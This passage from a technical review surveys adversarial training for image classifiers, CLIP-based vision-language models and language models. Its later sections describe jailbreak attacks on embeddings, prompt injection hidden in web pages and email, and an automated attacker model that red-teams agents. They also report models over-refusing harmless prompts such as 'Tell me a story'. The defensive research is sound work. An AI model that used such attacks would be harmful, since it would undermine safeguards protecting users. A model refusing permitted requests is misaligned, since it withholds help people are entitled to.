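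- **RIVAL10** and **Salient ImageNet-1M** mark which parts of each image belong to the object or to other core features. Adding noise to different regions showed that l2 training made networks relatively less sensitive to the core regions on both datasets. The l-infinity networks showed this only on RIVAL10.

The evidence is strong and matches the theory for l2 perturbations, but it is weak for l-infinity perturbations, which are the more common threat model. In the l-infinity case, background reliance rises in about half the networks.

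Moayeri and colleagues also planted a spurious feature in CIFAR-10 by tinting most images of five classes slightly red and most images of the other five slightly green. They then attacked ordinarily trained networks on test images with the same tints. Accuracy under attack rose with the strength of the correlation between tint and class, and the benefit was up to four times as large as on clean images. This case is artificial, but it shows that a spurious feature can help a network resist an attack.

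Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found conditions under which perturbations instead make a model less reliant on spurious features (*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*). They used linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature, and varied how well each feature separates the classes and how often the two agree. To keep the mathematics manageable, they trained a classifier on clean data, perturbed the data once against it, trained a second classifier on the perturbed data, and tested both on data without the spurious correlation.

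With l-infinity perturbations and a moderate correlation, the second classifier was more accurate over a wide range of settings. With a very strong correlation, it was more accurate only if the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious one. If the spurious feature separated them better, perturbations of either norm could reduce accuracy. The l2 perturbations gave no consistent benefit.

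This refines Moayeri and colleagues' result more than it contradicts it, since both papers find that l-infinity training does harm when the spurious feature is the larger or clearer one. The new evidence is limited to two-dimensional artificial data, although standard adversarial training on that data followed the same pattern. Nobody has a good way to measure how separable a background is in photographs, so the conditions are hard to check in advance.

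### One perturbation for each environment

Xin and colleagues tried to combine the two ideas in domain-wise adversarial training. Their method keeps one perturbation per environment and adds it to every image from that environment, whereas standard adversarial training finds a separate perturbation for each image. For each batch, the method moves the shared perturbation one step in the direction that raises the batch's average loss, projects it back into the ball, and trains the network on the perturbed images. The shared perturbation is meant to capture what the images have in common, such as green grass, and leave the individual animals mostly intact.

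For small perturbations, the two methods amount to different penalties on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

standard: average loss + ε · average of ‖gradient‖

domain-wise: average loss + ε · ‖average gradient‖, in each environment

The IRMv1 penalty measures the effect of rescaling every output. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the output by 1.01 has the same effect as multiplying every pixel by 1.01. IRMv1 therefore penalises sensitivity to one particular perturbation, a uniform brightening of all the images in an environment. An attacker on CIFAR-10 can alter any of 3,072 input values and choose a different perturbation for each image.

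The domain-wise penalty covers every direction, but it averages over images. If raising a pixel increases the loss on one image and lowers it equally on another, the average gradient at that pixel is zero, and so is the penalty. An attacker who perturbs each image separately would still raise the loss on both. The method therefore gives little reason to expect protection against anything except a single perturbation applied to many images.

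Xin and colleagues tested it on four datasets where the test environment differs from the training environments. These include NICO, which has images of objects in different contexts, and Terra Incognita, which has photos of animals taken by cameras at different locations.

| Training | Coloured MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 42.0% |
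| Standard adversarial training | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| Domain-wise adversarial training | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

The domain-wise method beats ERM on all four datasets, but only the gain on Coloured MNIST is large, and that gain depends on choosing the settings with data from the test environment. When Xin and colleagues chose them with data from the training environments instead, the method scored 52.1% and ERM 52.0%. On NICO, the half-point gain is smaller than the reported margin of error.

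All of these tests measure accuracy under a shift between data sources. Xin and colleagues did not attack the domain-wise networks or the IRM ones. The training perturbations were also not always small. On Coloured MNIST and PACS, the hyperparameter search allowed an l2 norm of up to 100, while the usual attack budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

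## Can a model be trained to resist attacks it has not seen?

Xin and colleagues used data sources as environments. Each kind of attack could also be treated as an environment, with the model trained to do equally well against all of them. This might help because adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation it trains on. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on l-infinity attacks. Its accuracy was 50.7% against l-infinity attacks but only 16.0% against l1 attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several norms. On average, their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below their l-infinity accuracy.

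The l-infinity and l1 norms allow very different changes. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every value in a CIFAR-10 image change slightly, by a total of up to 96. The usual l1 budget of 12 is an eighth of that total, but it is enough to switch a dozen values from 0 to 1. A network that resists faint changes across the whole image may still be fooled by a few extreme ones.

### Why one kind of robustness can rule out another

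Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that in some tasks no classifier can resist attacks in both norms. They used Tsipras and colleagues' task, in which one strong feature equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and 100 weak features each average 0.3 times the label.

An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.6 can reverse all the weak features but can't flip the strong one. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but can take only 2 off the weak features' total, which averages 30. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy against the l-infinity attacker and 0% against the l1 attacker. A classifier that adds up the weak features has 0.1% accuracy against the l-infinity attacker and 99.7% against the l1 attacker.

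Combining the strong and weak features doesn't help. After the l-infinity attack, an example labelled +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.3. After the l1 attack, an example labelled −1 looks exactly the same. Any label a classifier gives is wrong for one of the two, so no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for l-infinity noise combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. The conflict is much milder on real images. They trained one CIFAR-10 network on both l-infinity and l1 attacks, and it classified 61.1% of test images correctly under both. Networks trained separately on each attack scored 71.0% and 66.2%, so a single network could have reached 66.2% at best.

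### Training on several norms at once

The usual measure here is union accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in a set. There are three standard ways to train for it:

- **Average.** Run a separate attack for each norm and minimise the average of the resulting losses.
- **Max.** Run the same attacks, but train only on the one that causes the highest loss for each image.
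- **Multi-steepest descent.** Run a single attack. At every step, try one step for each norm, project each result onto that norm's ball, and continue from whichever has the highest loss.

The first two come from Tramèr and Boneh and the third from Maini and colleagues, who compared them on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1:

| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
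|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi-steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The max loss would equal the robust loss for the union if the attacks found the true worst perturbations. But it did worse than averaging here and better on MNIST, where it scored 42.1%, compared with 34.9% for averaging and 58.4% for multi-steepest descent. Maini and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to training runs that settle in poor local minima.

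On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on l-infinity attacks learn to set faint pixels, those below a threshold, to zero. An l1 or l2 attacker can push a pixel past the threshold, but PGD doesn't find this attack because the gradient below the threshold is zero. Tramèr and Boneh found that training on all three norms produced the same thresholds. The network appeared to resist l1 and l2 attacks, but its accuracy was only about 52% once they added attacks that don't use gradients.

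Union accuracy also covers only attackers who use one kind of perturbation at a time. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on l-infinity noise and rotations, and its union accuracy was 65.7%. An attacker who combined a smaller rotation with weaker noise reduced its accuracy to 56.0%.

### Attacks as environments

Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, applied risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences in loss between environments, to a set of attacks:

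loss = average of Lₐ + β · variance of Lₐ, over all training attacks a

Lₐ is the average loss under attack a, and β was 10 in most of their experiments. Suppose a network's losses under three attacks are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The variance is 0.107, so the REx loss is 0.6 + 1.07 = 1.67. Here is how the objectives rank this network against two alternatives:

| Losses under the three attacks | Average | Highest | REx, β = 10 |
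|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

REx ranks the second network above the first, which makes sense if the attacker will choose the most damaging attack. But it also ranks the third network above the first, although the third is worse against two of the attacks and no better against the remaining one.

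This happens because the gradient gives each of the n attacks a weight of (1 + 2β(Lₐ − average))/n. For the first network the weights are −2.33, 0.33 and 3, so training raises the loss on the easiest attack and lowers it on the hardest. Ibrahim and colleagues count unperturbed images as one of the environments, normally the easiest, so one would expect clean accuracy to fall.

The main CIFAR-10 experiment used a ResNet-18. The averaging and REx networks were trained on unperturbed images and three attacks: l-infinity PGD, DeepFool (which looks for the nearest decision boundary) and Carlini–Wagner (which looks for the smallest l2 change that causes an error, with no fixed limit on size). The variance penalty was added partway through training. The tests included AutoAttack and harder settings of the training attacks, such as PGD at 12/255 instead of 8/255.

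| Training | Clean | Carlini–Wagner | Attacks new to every network | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity PGD only | 80.8% | 17.4% | 28.9% | 16.9% |
| Average | 80.0% | 14.5% | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Average with REx | 76.8% | 29.6% | 27.9% | 23.5% |
| Multi-steepest descent | 78.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 16.5% |
| Multi-steepest descent with REx | 77.4% | 20.9% | 30.3% | 19.6% |

The last two columns give accuracy under the whole set of attacks, except one Carlini–Wagner setting that broke nearly every network. REx raised the best result against all attacks from 16.9% to 23.5%. However, the 16.9% belongs to the network trained only on l-infinity PGD, and most of REx's lead over it comes from Carlini–Wagner, which only the REx network of the two was trained on. Against the attacks that were new to every network, averaging with REx scored a point lower than plain l-infinity training, and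 only multi-steepest descent with REx did slightly better.

The best evidence for resistance to unseen attacks comes from two perturbations that aren't limited by a norm. Against an attack that shifts an image's colours, averaging with REx reached 63.5%, compared with 50.5% for l-infinity training and 24.5% for averaging alone. Against one that slightly warps the image, averaging with REx reached 31.8%, l-infinity training 12.1% and averaging alone 4.0%.

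On MNIST, Ibrahim and colleagues used a small, three-layer fully connected network. REx raised accuracy against all attacks from 3.4% to 25.9%, but lowered clean accuracy from 99.0% to 90.0%. The gain depended heavily on the training attacks, and when these were PGD in the three norms, REx raised accuracy only from 1.2% to 8.1%. These figures exclude PGD at 0.4 instead of the usual 0.3, which reduced every network's accuracy to about 5% or less.

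These results show that balancing the losses can help, but they are weak evidence that invariance itself is a defence. The experiments added REx to adversarial training, and the gradient weights show that it works largely by giving more weight to the hardest attacks. Absolute accuracy is also low, with the best CIFAR-10 network failing on more than three-quarters of the images. The experiments do not show whether the gain would hold in a much larger network trained on generated data.

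This setting also doesn't match the theory behind REx, which assumes fixed environments. The attacks adapt to the network's current weights, so every environment changes during training. After training, an attacker can design an attack that is neither a mixture nor an extrapolation of the training attacks.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, look for invariance in the features instead of the losses. Their method learns features that stay the same across attacks and still identify the class, and uses them to remove the adversarial noise. An extra term keeps the features from being biased towards the attacks seen in training. They report better protection than earlier defences, especially against unseen attacks and against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. The method still learns what counts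 as noise from known attacks, so it could fail to remove a new kind of perturbation.

### Limiting how far any attack can move the output

A different approach is to make the network's scores less sensitive in general. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, add a penalty to adversarial training:

loss = adversarial loss + λ · max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂, over all allowed x′

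Here h(x) is the network's list of scores for the image x. The penalty is similar to the one in TRADES, but it compares raw scores instead of probabilities. A CIFAR-10 network trained on l2 attacks had 69.7% accuracy against them but only 2.08% against image warping, which it had not seen in training. With the penalty, accuracy against warping rose to 48.23%, l2 accuracy stayed the same, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. The benefit varies a lot, though. In a separate comparison with the penalty at half strength, accuracy against warping was only 17.44%.

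Dai and colleagues support the penalty with a theorem that bounds the difference in loss between two attacks. Apart from a sampling error, this difference is at most a constant times the sum of how far each attack can move the scores. The penalty directly reduces only how far the training attack can move them, so the bound still allows a large difference if an unseen attack can move them a long way.

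In a broader test, they trained networks on a single norm with several versions of the penalty, then tested them on 12 attacks, including simulated snow, elastic distortion and kaleidoscope patterns. Average accuracy was around 50%, but no network classified more than 8.36% of images correctly under all 12. The best result came from a version that used random noise in place of an attack. Another version, from *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), penalises the largest distance between the outputs for any two allowed perturbations of the same image. It reached 5.40% at best.

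Waiting for a new attack to appear and then training on it can make a model less robust to earlier attacks. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the l2 network on warping alone, its accuracy against l2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.45%. Fine-tuning it next on l-infinity attacks cut its accuracy against warping from 54.5% to 11.17%. The penalty made both drops smaller but didn't prevent them.

### Higher union accuracy from matching predictions

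Equal losses don't guarantee a high union accuracy, which is the share of images a network classifies correctly under every attack. If a network gets 50% of images right under each of two attacks, its union accuracy is 50% when those are the same images, but zero when they don't overlap.

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) identify l-infinity and l1 as the pair of norms most in conflict for CIFAR-10. For each image, they train on the worse of the two attacks and add a KL divergence that pulls the network's prediction under one attack towards a target, its prediction under the other. They apply the divergence only when the target is correct, to avoid pulling predictions towards wrong answers.

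Fine-tuning existing robust networks this way gave union accuracies of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. On a separate set of unseen attacks, union accuracy was 26.1%. *S2O* (2026) adds a regulariser based on the statistics of the weights to this framework, and reports the best union accuracy to date for two sets of budgets. (Some figures in this literature aren't comparable. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the mean of two norms' accuracies, which can be much higher than the share of images that survive both.)

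Another option is to use different weights for different norms. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, train one network on l1 attacks and another on l-infinity attacks, then find a curved path between their weights along which the loss stays low. Networks near each end resist that end's norm best, while l2 robustness peaks in between. For its most sensitive layers, the final model uses several networks from the path as "experts", and a small router picks one expert per layer for each image. An attacker could try to steer an image towards an expert that is weak against the attack, so Zhang and Wang exclude experts with poor worst-case robustness. The model's union accuracy exceeded that of the strongest earlier method they tested by 2.37 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

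### Does equalising still beat averaging?

The answer depends on whether one measures average or worst-case accuracy. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on 21 attacks, including fog, blur and attacks under three norms. Averaging over all the attacks gave a weighted average accuracy of 51.46%. Picking one attack at a time, favouring those the network handles worst, gave 51.50%. Their method, which favours attacks whose recent use lowered the losses most, gave 51.79%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The practical advantage is speed, since averaging ran all 21 attacks at every step and took about 20 times as long. All 21 attacks appeared in training, so the experiment doesn't test unseen ones.

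Dai and colleagues also measured the worst case. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on l2, l-infinity, warping and colour attacks:

| Training | Clean | Average over attacks | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61 |
| Average | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 52 |
| One random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13 |
| Attacks added one by one, with the penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 27 |

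Concentrating on the worst attack gave union accuracy seven points higher than averaging did, but almost the same average accuracy. In Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result, averaging had the higher union accuracy, so the ranking evidently depends on the attacks and the training details. Training on all the attacks from the start did better than adding them one by one on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, although adding them one by one looks attractive here.

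Neither group's main comparison includes REx. A fair test would train a large network with each of REx, max and averaging, using the same attacks and the same amount of tuning, and then measure union accuracy on kinds of perturbation not used in training.

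## Do these methods work for language and vision-language models?

Adversarial training works well for image inputs to large pretrained models. For text, it stops many known attacks, but its benefit against a new attack depends heavily on how closely that attack resembles the ones used in training.

An attacker who perturbs an image is limited to the same l-infinity ball as on CIFAR-10, although the model may now write a paragraph instead of choosing one of ten labels. This limit doesn't carry over to text, because a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words) that can't be changed by a small percentage. Researchers also don't agree on which edits to text count as small. Adding "not" to a film review can reverse its meaning, while rewriting every sentence may preserve it. Training either kind of model from scratch is also expensive, so most defences fine-tune a finished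 model instead.

### Repairing the image encoder

Many vision-language models process images with CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder that turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because the captions can name classes that nobody trained CLIP to recognise. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, passes the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. A weakness in the encoder, or a repair to it, therefore affects every model built on it.

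Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, compare two ways to fine-tune the image encoder φ. Both use PGD to find the perturbation δ:

TeCoA: minimise the average of max CE( similarities of φ(x + δ) to the class captions, y )

FARE: minimise the average of max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

TeCoA, the earlier method, is ordinary adversarial training with captions in place of a final layer. FARE needs no labels or captions. Its attack moves the picture's embedding as far as it can from the embedding that the original encoder φ₀ gives the clean picture, and training reduces that distance.

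TeCoA trains only on the captions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it can distort how the encoder handles everything else. Its loss also relies on cosine similarity, which does not depend on an embedding's length. Tripling every embedding's length would leave the loss unchanged but give LLaVA's language model, which uses the length, very different inputs. FARE preserves both length and direction. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away, its cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most 0.1.

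Either kind of fine-tuning takes two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the results on ImageNet and on 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning. Training and the AutoAttack evaluation both used an l-infinity limit of 4/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, attacked |
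|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |
| CARE | 78.1% | 47.1% | 62.2% | 34.5% |

TeCoA is much better on the classes used in its training, but it loses 19 points of clean accuracy elsewhere. CARE, Nguyen and colleagues' own method, trains one encoder with each loss, keeps their outputs on clean images similar, and averages their weights into a third encoder. Its advantage may depend on model size. On a smaller CLIP model, CARE had the best clean accuracy overall, but its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 25.4%, below TeCoA's 28.6%.

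CLIP's text encoder can be attacked too. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP needs a robust text encoder and proposes LEAF, a method for training one.

### Adversarial pretraining

Fine-tuning on ImageNet may be too narrow to protect a model that has to handle any image. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a CLIP model, called ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start. CLIP normally learns by matching each picture in a batch to its own caption. ΔCLIP learns the same way, but an attack first perturbs the pictures so that they match the wrong captions.

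To make this affordable, they did most of the training on small images with weak attacks:

| Image width | Attack steps | Limit | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The whole run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. At 4/255, ΔCLIP and TeCoA had almost the same clean accuracy on ImageNet, but ΔCLIP had 60.0% robust accuracy and TeCoA 42.5%. The difference was much larger on Stanford Cars, a test of identifying car models, where ΔCLIP scored 88.0% under attack and FARE 12.7%. Satellite images were an exception, with 5.0% for ΔCLIP and 11.1% for FARE.

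ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the TeCoA and FARE encoders, so these comparisons overstate what pretraining alone achieves. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) removed this difference by using an adversarially pretrained encoder the same size as CLIP's. They built versions of LLaVA on several encoders and attacked them at 8/255, twice the limit used to train FARE. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The figures are averages over two captioning datasets and four sets of questions about images.

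| Encoder | Training of LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Ordinary | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Original CLIP | Adversarial | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| FARE | Ordinary | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially pretrained | Ordinary | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Adversarially pretrained | Adversarial | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

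Pretraining triples FARE's caption score under attack, and the clean scores are close to the original CLIP's. Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on paired images and text matters most, because an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did worse than FARE. But that encoder was also smaller and was trained on far fewer images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of text from that of scale.

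The second row shows the most surprising result. Adversarially training LLaVA on top of the original CLIP encoder made it worse on clean images and gave no protection. When Wang and colleagues tried the same thing, their model collapsed completely. Malik and colleagues updated only the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder. If an attack can scramble the encoder's output, the language model has little information left to learn from. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues also updated the encoder, though slowly.

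With a robust encoder, this extra stage helps most against large perturbations. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it raised the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' LLaVA on one set of questions from 41.1% to 52.4%, but it lowered clean accuracy from 74.8% to 69.5%.

Open-ended output also makes an attack's success harder to define. An attacker may want to ruin a caption, or to make the model output a particular sentence, such as false financial advice. Wang and colleagues tested six such sentences on ten images each. At 16/255, the attack produced the attacker's sentence 65% of the time with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% with their best model. TeCoA resisted this attack more often than FARE, but its captions were worse even under weaker attacks. A model that makes little use of the image is hard to control through it, so a low attack success rate is hard to interpret without a measure of the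 model's usefulness.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Defences for language models mostly target jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) write in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that the model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. This replaces the earlier aim of keeping the answer the same under small changes to each input.

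Searching for the worst text is slow because the options can't be explored in small steps. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. R2D2, a 2024 method that trains on text attacks, needs about 2,570 passes through the model to produce one adversarial example.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid this search. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, and an embedding can change by any amount. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), runs ten PGD steps on the embeddings of a harmful request. Each embedding can move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. The attack raises the probability of a specific harmful answer, and training then minimises

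loss = −log P(refusal | attacked request) + log P(harmful answer | attacked request) − log P(good answer | ordinary request)

The last term preserves usefulness. Without a term like it, a model can satisfy the other two by refusing everything. The harmful-answer term has no lower limit, because log P keeps falling as P approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore add cut-offs to prevent over-optimisation.

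Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It compares the trained model with the original one:

h = log [ P(refusal) / P(harmful answer) ], under attack − the same quantity for the original model, without attack

loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

If β is 0.25, the target for h is 2. Training aims to multiply the original ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's probability by e², or about 7.4. Increasing the ratio beyond that raises the loss, which keeps the model from drifting too far.

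A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no real token, so an attacker who can only type text could not use it. Training on such perturbations still helped against text attacks. On 40 test requests, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. CAPO training without the perturbations gave no robustness, so the gain came from the perturbations rather than the extra fine-tuning. Xhonneux and colleagues needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

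They also found that the R2D2 model refused some harmless requests. The harmful requests used in training were mostly commands, and the model had learned to refuse commands as well as harmful content. It refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked politely. Standard multiple-choice benchmarks didn't reveal this because researchers usually run them without the formatting that marks a chat.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) moves the perturbation deeper into the model. It splits the network into an early part f and a later part g, and attacks the activations between them:

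output = g( f(x) + δ ), with the l2 norm of δ limited

It trains on pairs of harmless and harmful answers, much as CAT does, along with ordinary data. *MixAT* (2025) combines text attacks with embedding perturbations, on the grounds that each misses weaknesses that the other finds. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the embedding attack but gives harder examples more weight. It does this by minimising the worst average loss over all reweightings close to the original data.

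### Better coverage of harmful requests

These methods strengthen a model around the requests in its training set, which may contain only a few hundred. Hu and colleagues argue that natural requests unlike any of those are the bigger problem. Generated images eased the same shortage of data on CIFAR-10, and their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), similarly generates more training examples. A diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, writes 1,000 versions of each harmful request. DAT keeps the 16 most effective and applies the CAT attack to their embeddings. An extra KL term keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to the original ones.

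The table shows attack success rates for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 100 harmful requests. Under "Any attack", a request counts as broken if at least one of five attacks succeeded. The last column is the share of harmless prompts answered in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusals.

| Training | Optimised text attack | Generated requests | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
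|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated requests only | 20% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT has a large lead under "any attack", but nearly all of it comes from the generated requests. Those requests are produced with the same technique as DAT's training data, so the test favours DAT even though the harmful topics come from a different benchmark. Against the optimised text attack, DAT did slightly worse than CAT.

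DAT hardly changed scores on a general knowledge test. Its main drawback is that the model refused more harmless prompts, answering 20 percentage points fewer than before. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, DAT lowered the any-attack rate to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT, but the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 74.8% to 46.4%.

Hu and colleagues also set the perturbation limit to infinity and restricted the attack only by its number of steps. This worked, but unlike robust accuracy at 8/255, the result has no epsilon and does not measure robustness to a defined set of changes.

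The fifth row shows augmentation alone, with generated requests and no embedding attack. It protects well against requests of the same kind, but an attack that randomly changes the prompt still succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 0% against CAT. Simpler augmentation has a similar limit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on copies altered with synonyms, typos, and inserted or deleted words, and penalising output changes caused by random noise. According to the paper, such penalties usually take less computation than adversarial training but can be less effective against targeted attacks.

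The quality of generated attacks matters more than it did for images. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective versions of each request instead of the 16 most effective, robustness to generated requests fell from 78% to 39%. Training on just one effective version of each request gave 46%.

### Hostile instructions in web pages and files

Models that browse the web or read email are also exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the model reads. Embedding perturbations have been less useful here. *SecPO* (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. Training on a fixed set of written attacks gave an attack success rate of 1.8%, while six versions that used trainable embeddings instead gave between 2.2% and 7.0%. This shows that robustness to embedding attacks doesn't automatically carry over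 to text. It doesn't rule out CAT, however, because these versions inserted ten new embeddings into each example, whereas CAT slightly shifts the existing ones.

OpenAI trains its browser agent against attacks written by another language model. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to find prompt injections that work on the agent. It then trained the agent on the successful injections and released the new version to all users.

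OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a larger version of this approach. The attacker, GPT-Red, trains at the same time as a group of defender models. It earns a reward when an injection succeeds, and the defenders earn one for resisting the injection and completing the user's original task. Rewarding task completion discourages defenders from simply refusing. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as an email or part of a file. In effect, this is the min-max problem with a language model doing the maximising and a limit on what the attacker can control instead of on the distance between the original and perturbed inputs.

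OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. The model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of general capability and tested separately for excessive refusals.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker that broke an earlier model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of a set of new scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. But the 0.05% figure is GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, although the test environments were new. It is also a rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 2,000 of them would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One class of attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says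 only that the rate is "below 10%" for the new model.

OpenAI combines training with monitoring, system-level safeguards and confirmation requests, and doesn't present training as sufficient. According to the 2025 document, prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A related OpenAI training method, Instruction Hierarchy, teaches models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones.

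### Invariant language models

Researchers applied invariant learning to language models with the same hope that it might help against attackers. The abstract of a talk by West (2021), *Enhancing the robustness of massive language models via invariant risk minimization*, begins with the observation that adversarial attacks easily fool language models, but the results it describes concern only text from new sources.

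Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, give the details of this work, a collaboration between the Swiss university EPFL and Microsoft. They use a version of IRM that needs no penalty. Each environment has its own output layer, or head, on top of a shared network, and the model predicts a missing word from the average of all the heads:

prediction = softmax( average over environments of headₑ( network(x) ) )

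Training alternates between environments. At each step, a batch from one environment updates the shared network and that environment's head, while the other heads stay fixed. Training should converge to a point where changing any one environment's head alone cannot improve the joint prediction, and such a point provably solves the IRM problem.

They tested this on two small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa:

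- **Noise.** One environment contained clean Wikipedia articles and the other contained the same kind of article with its web-page code. On clean text, DistilBERT's perplexity was 4.43 with invariant training and 4.71 with ordinary training. (Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is hesitating between, so lower is better.) A control that updated every head on every batch reached only 4.66, so taking turns mattered.
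- **Gender bias.** One environment swapped gendered words, such as "he" and "she". Ordinary training removed the bias only when the two environments were about the same size. Invariant training did as well when the swapped environment was a tenth the size of the other.
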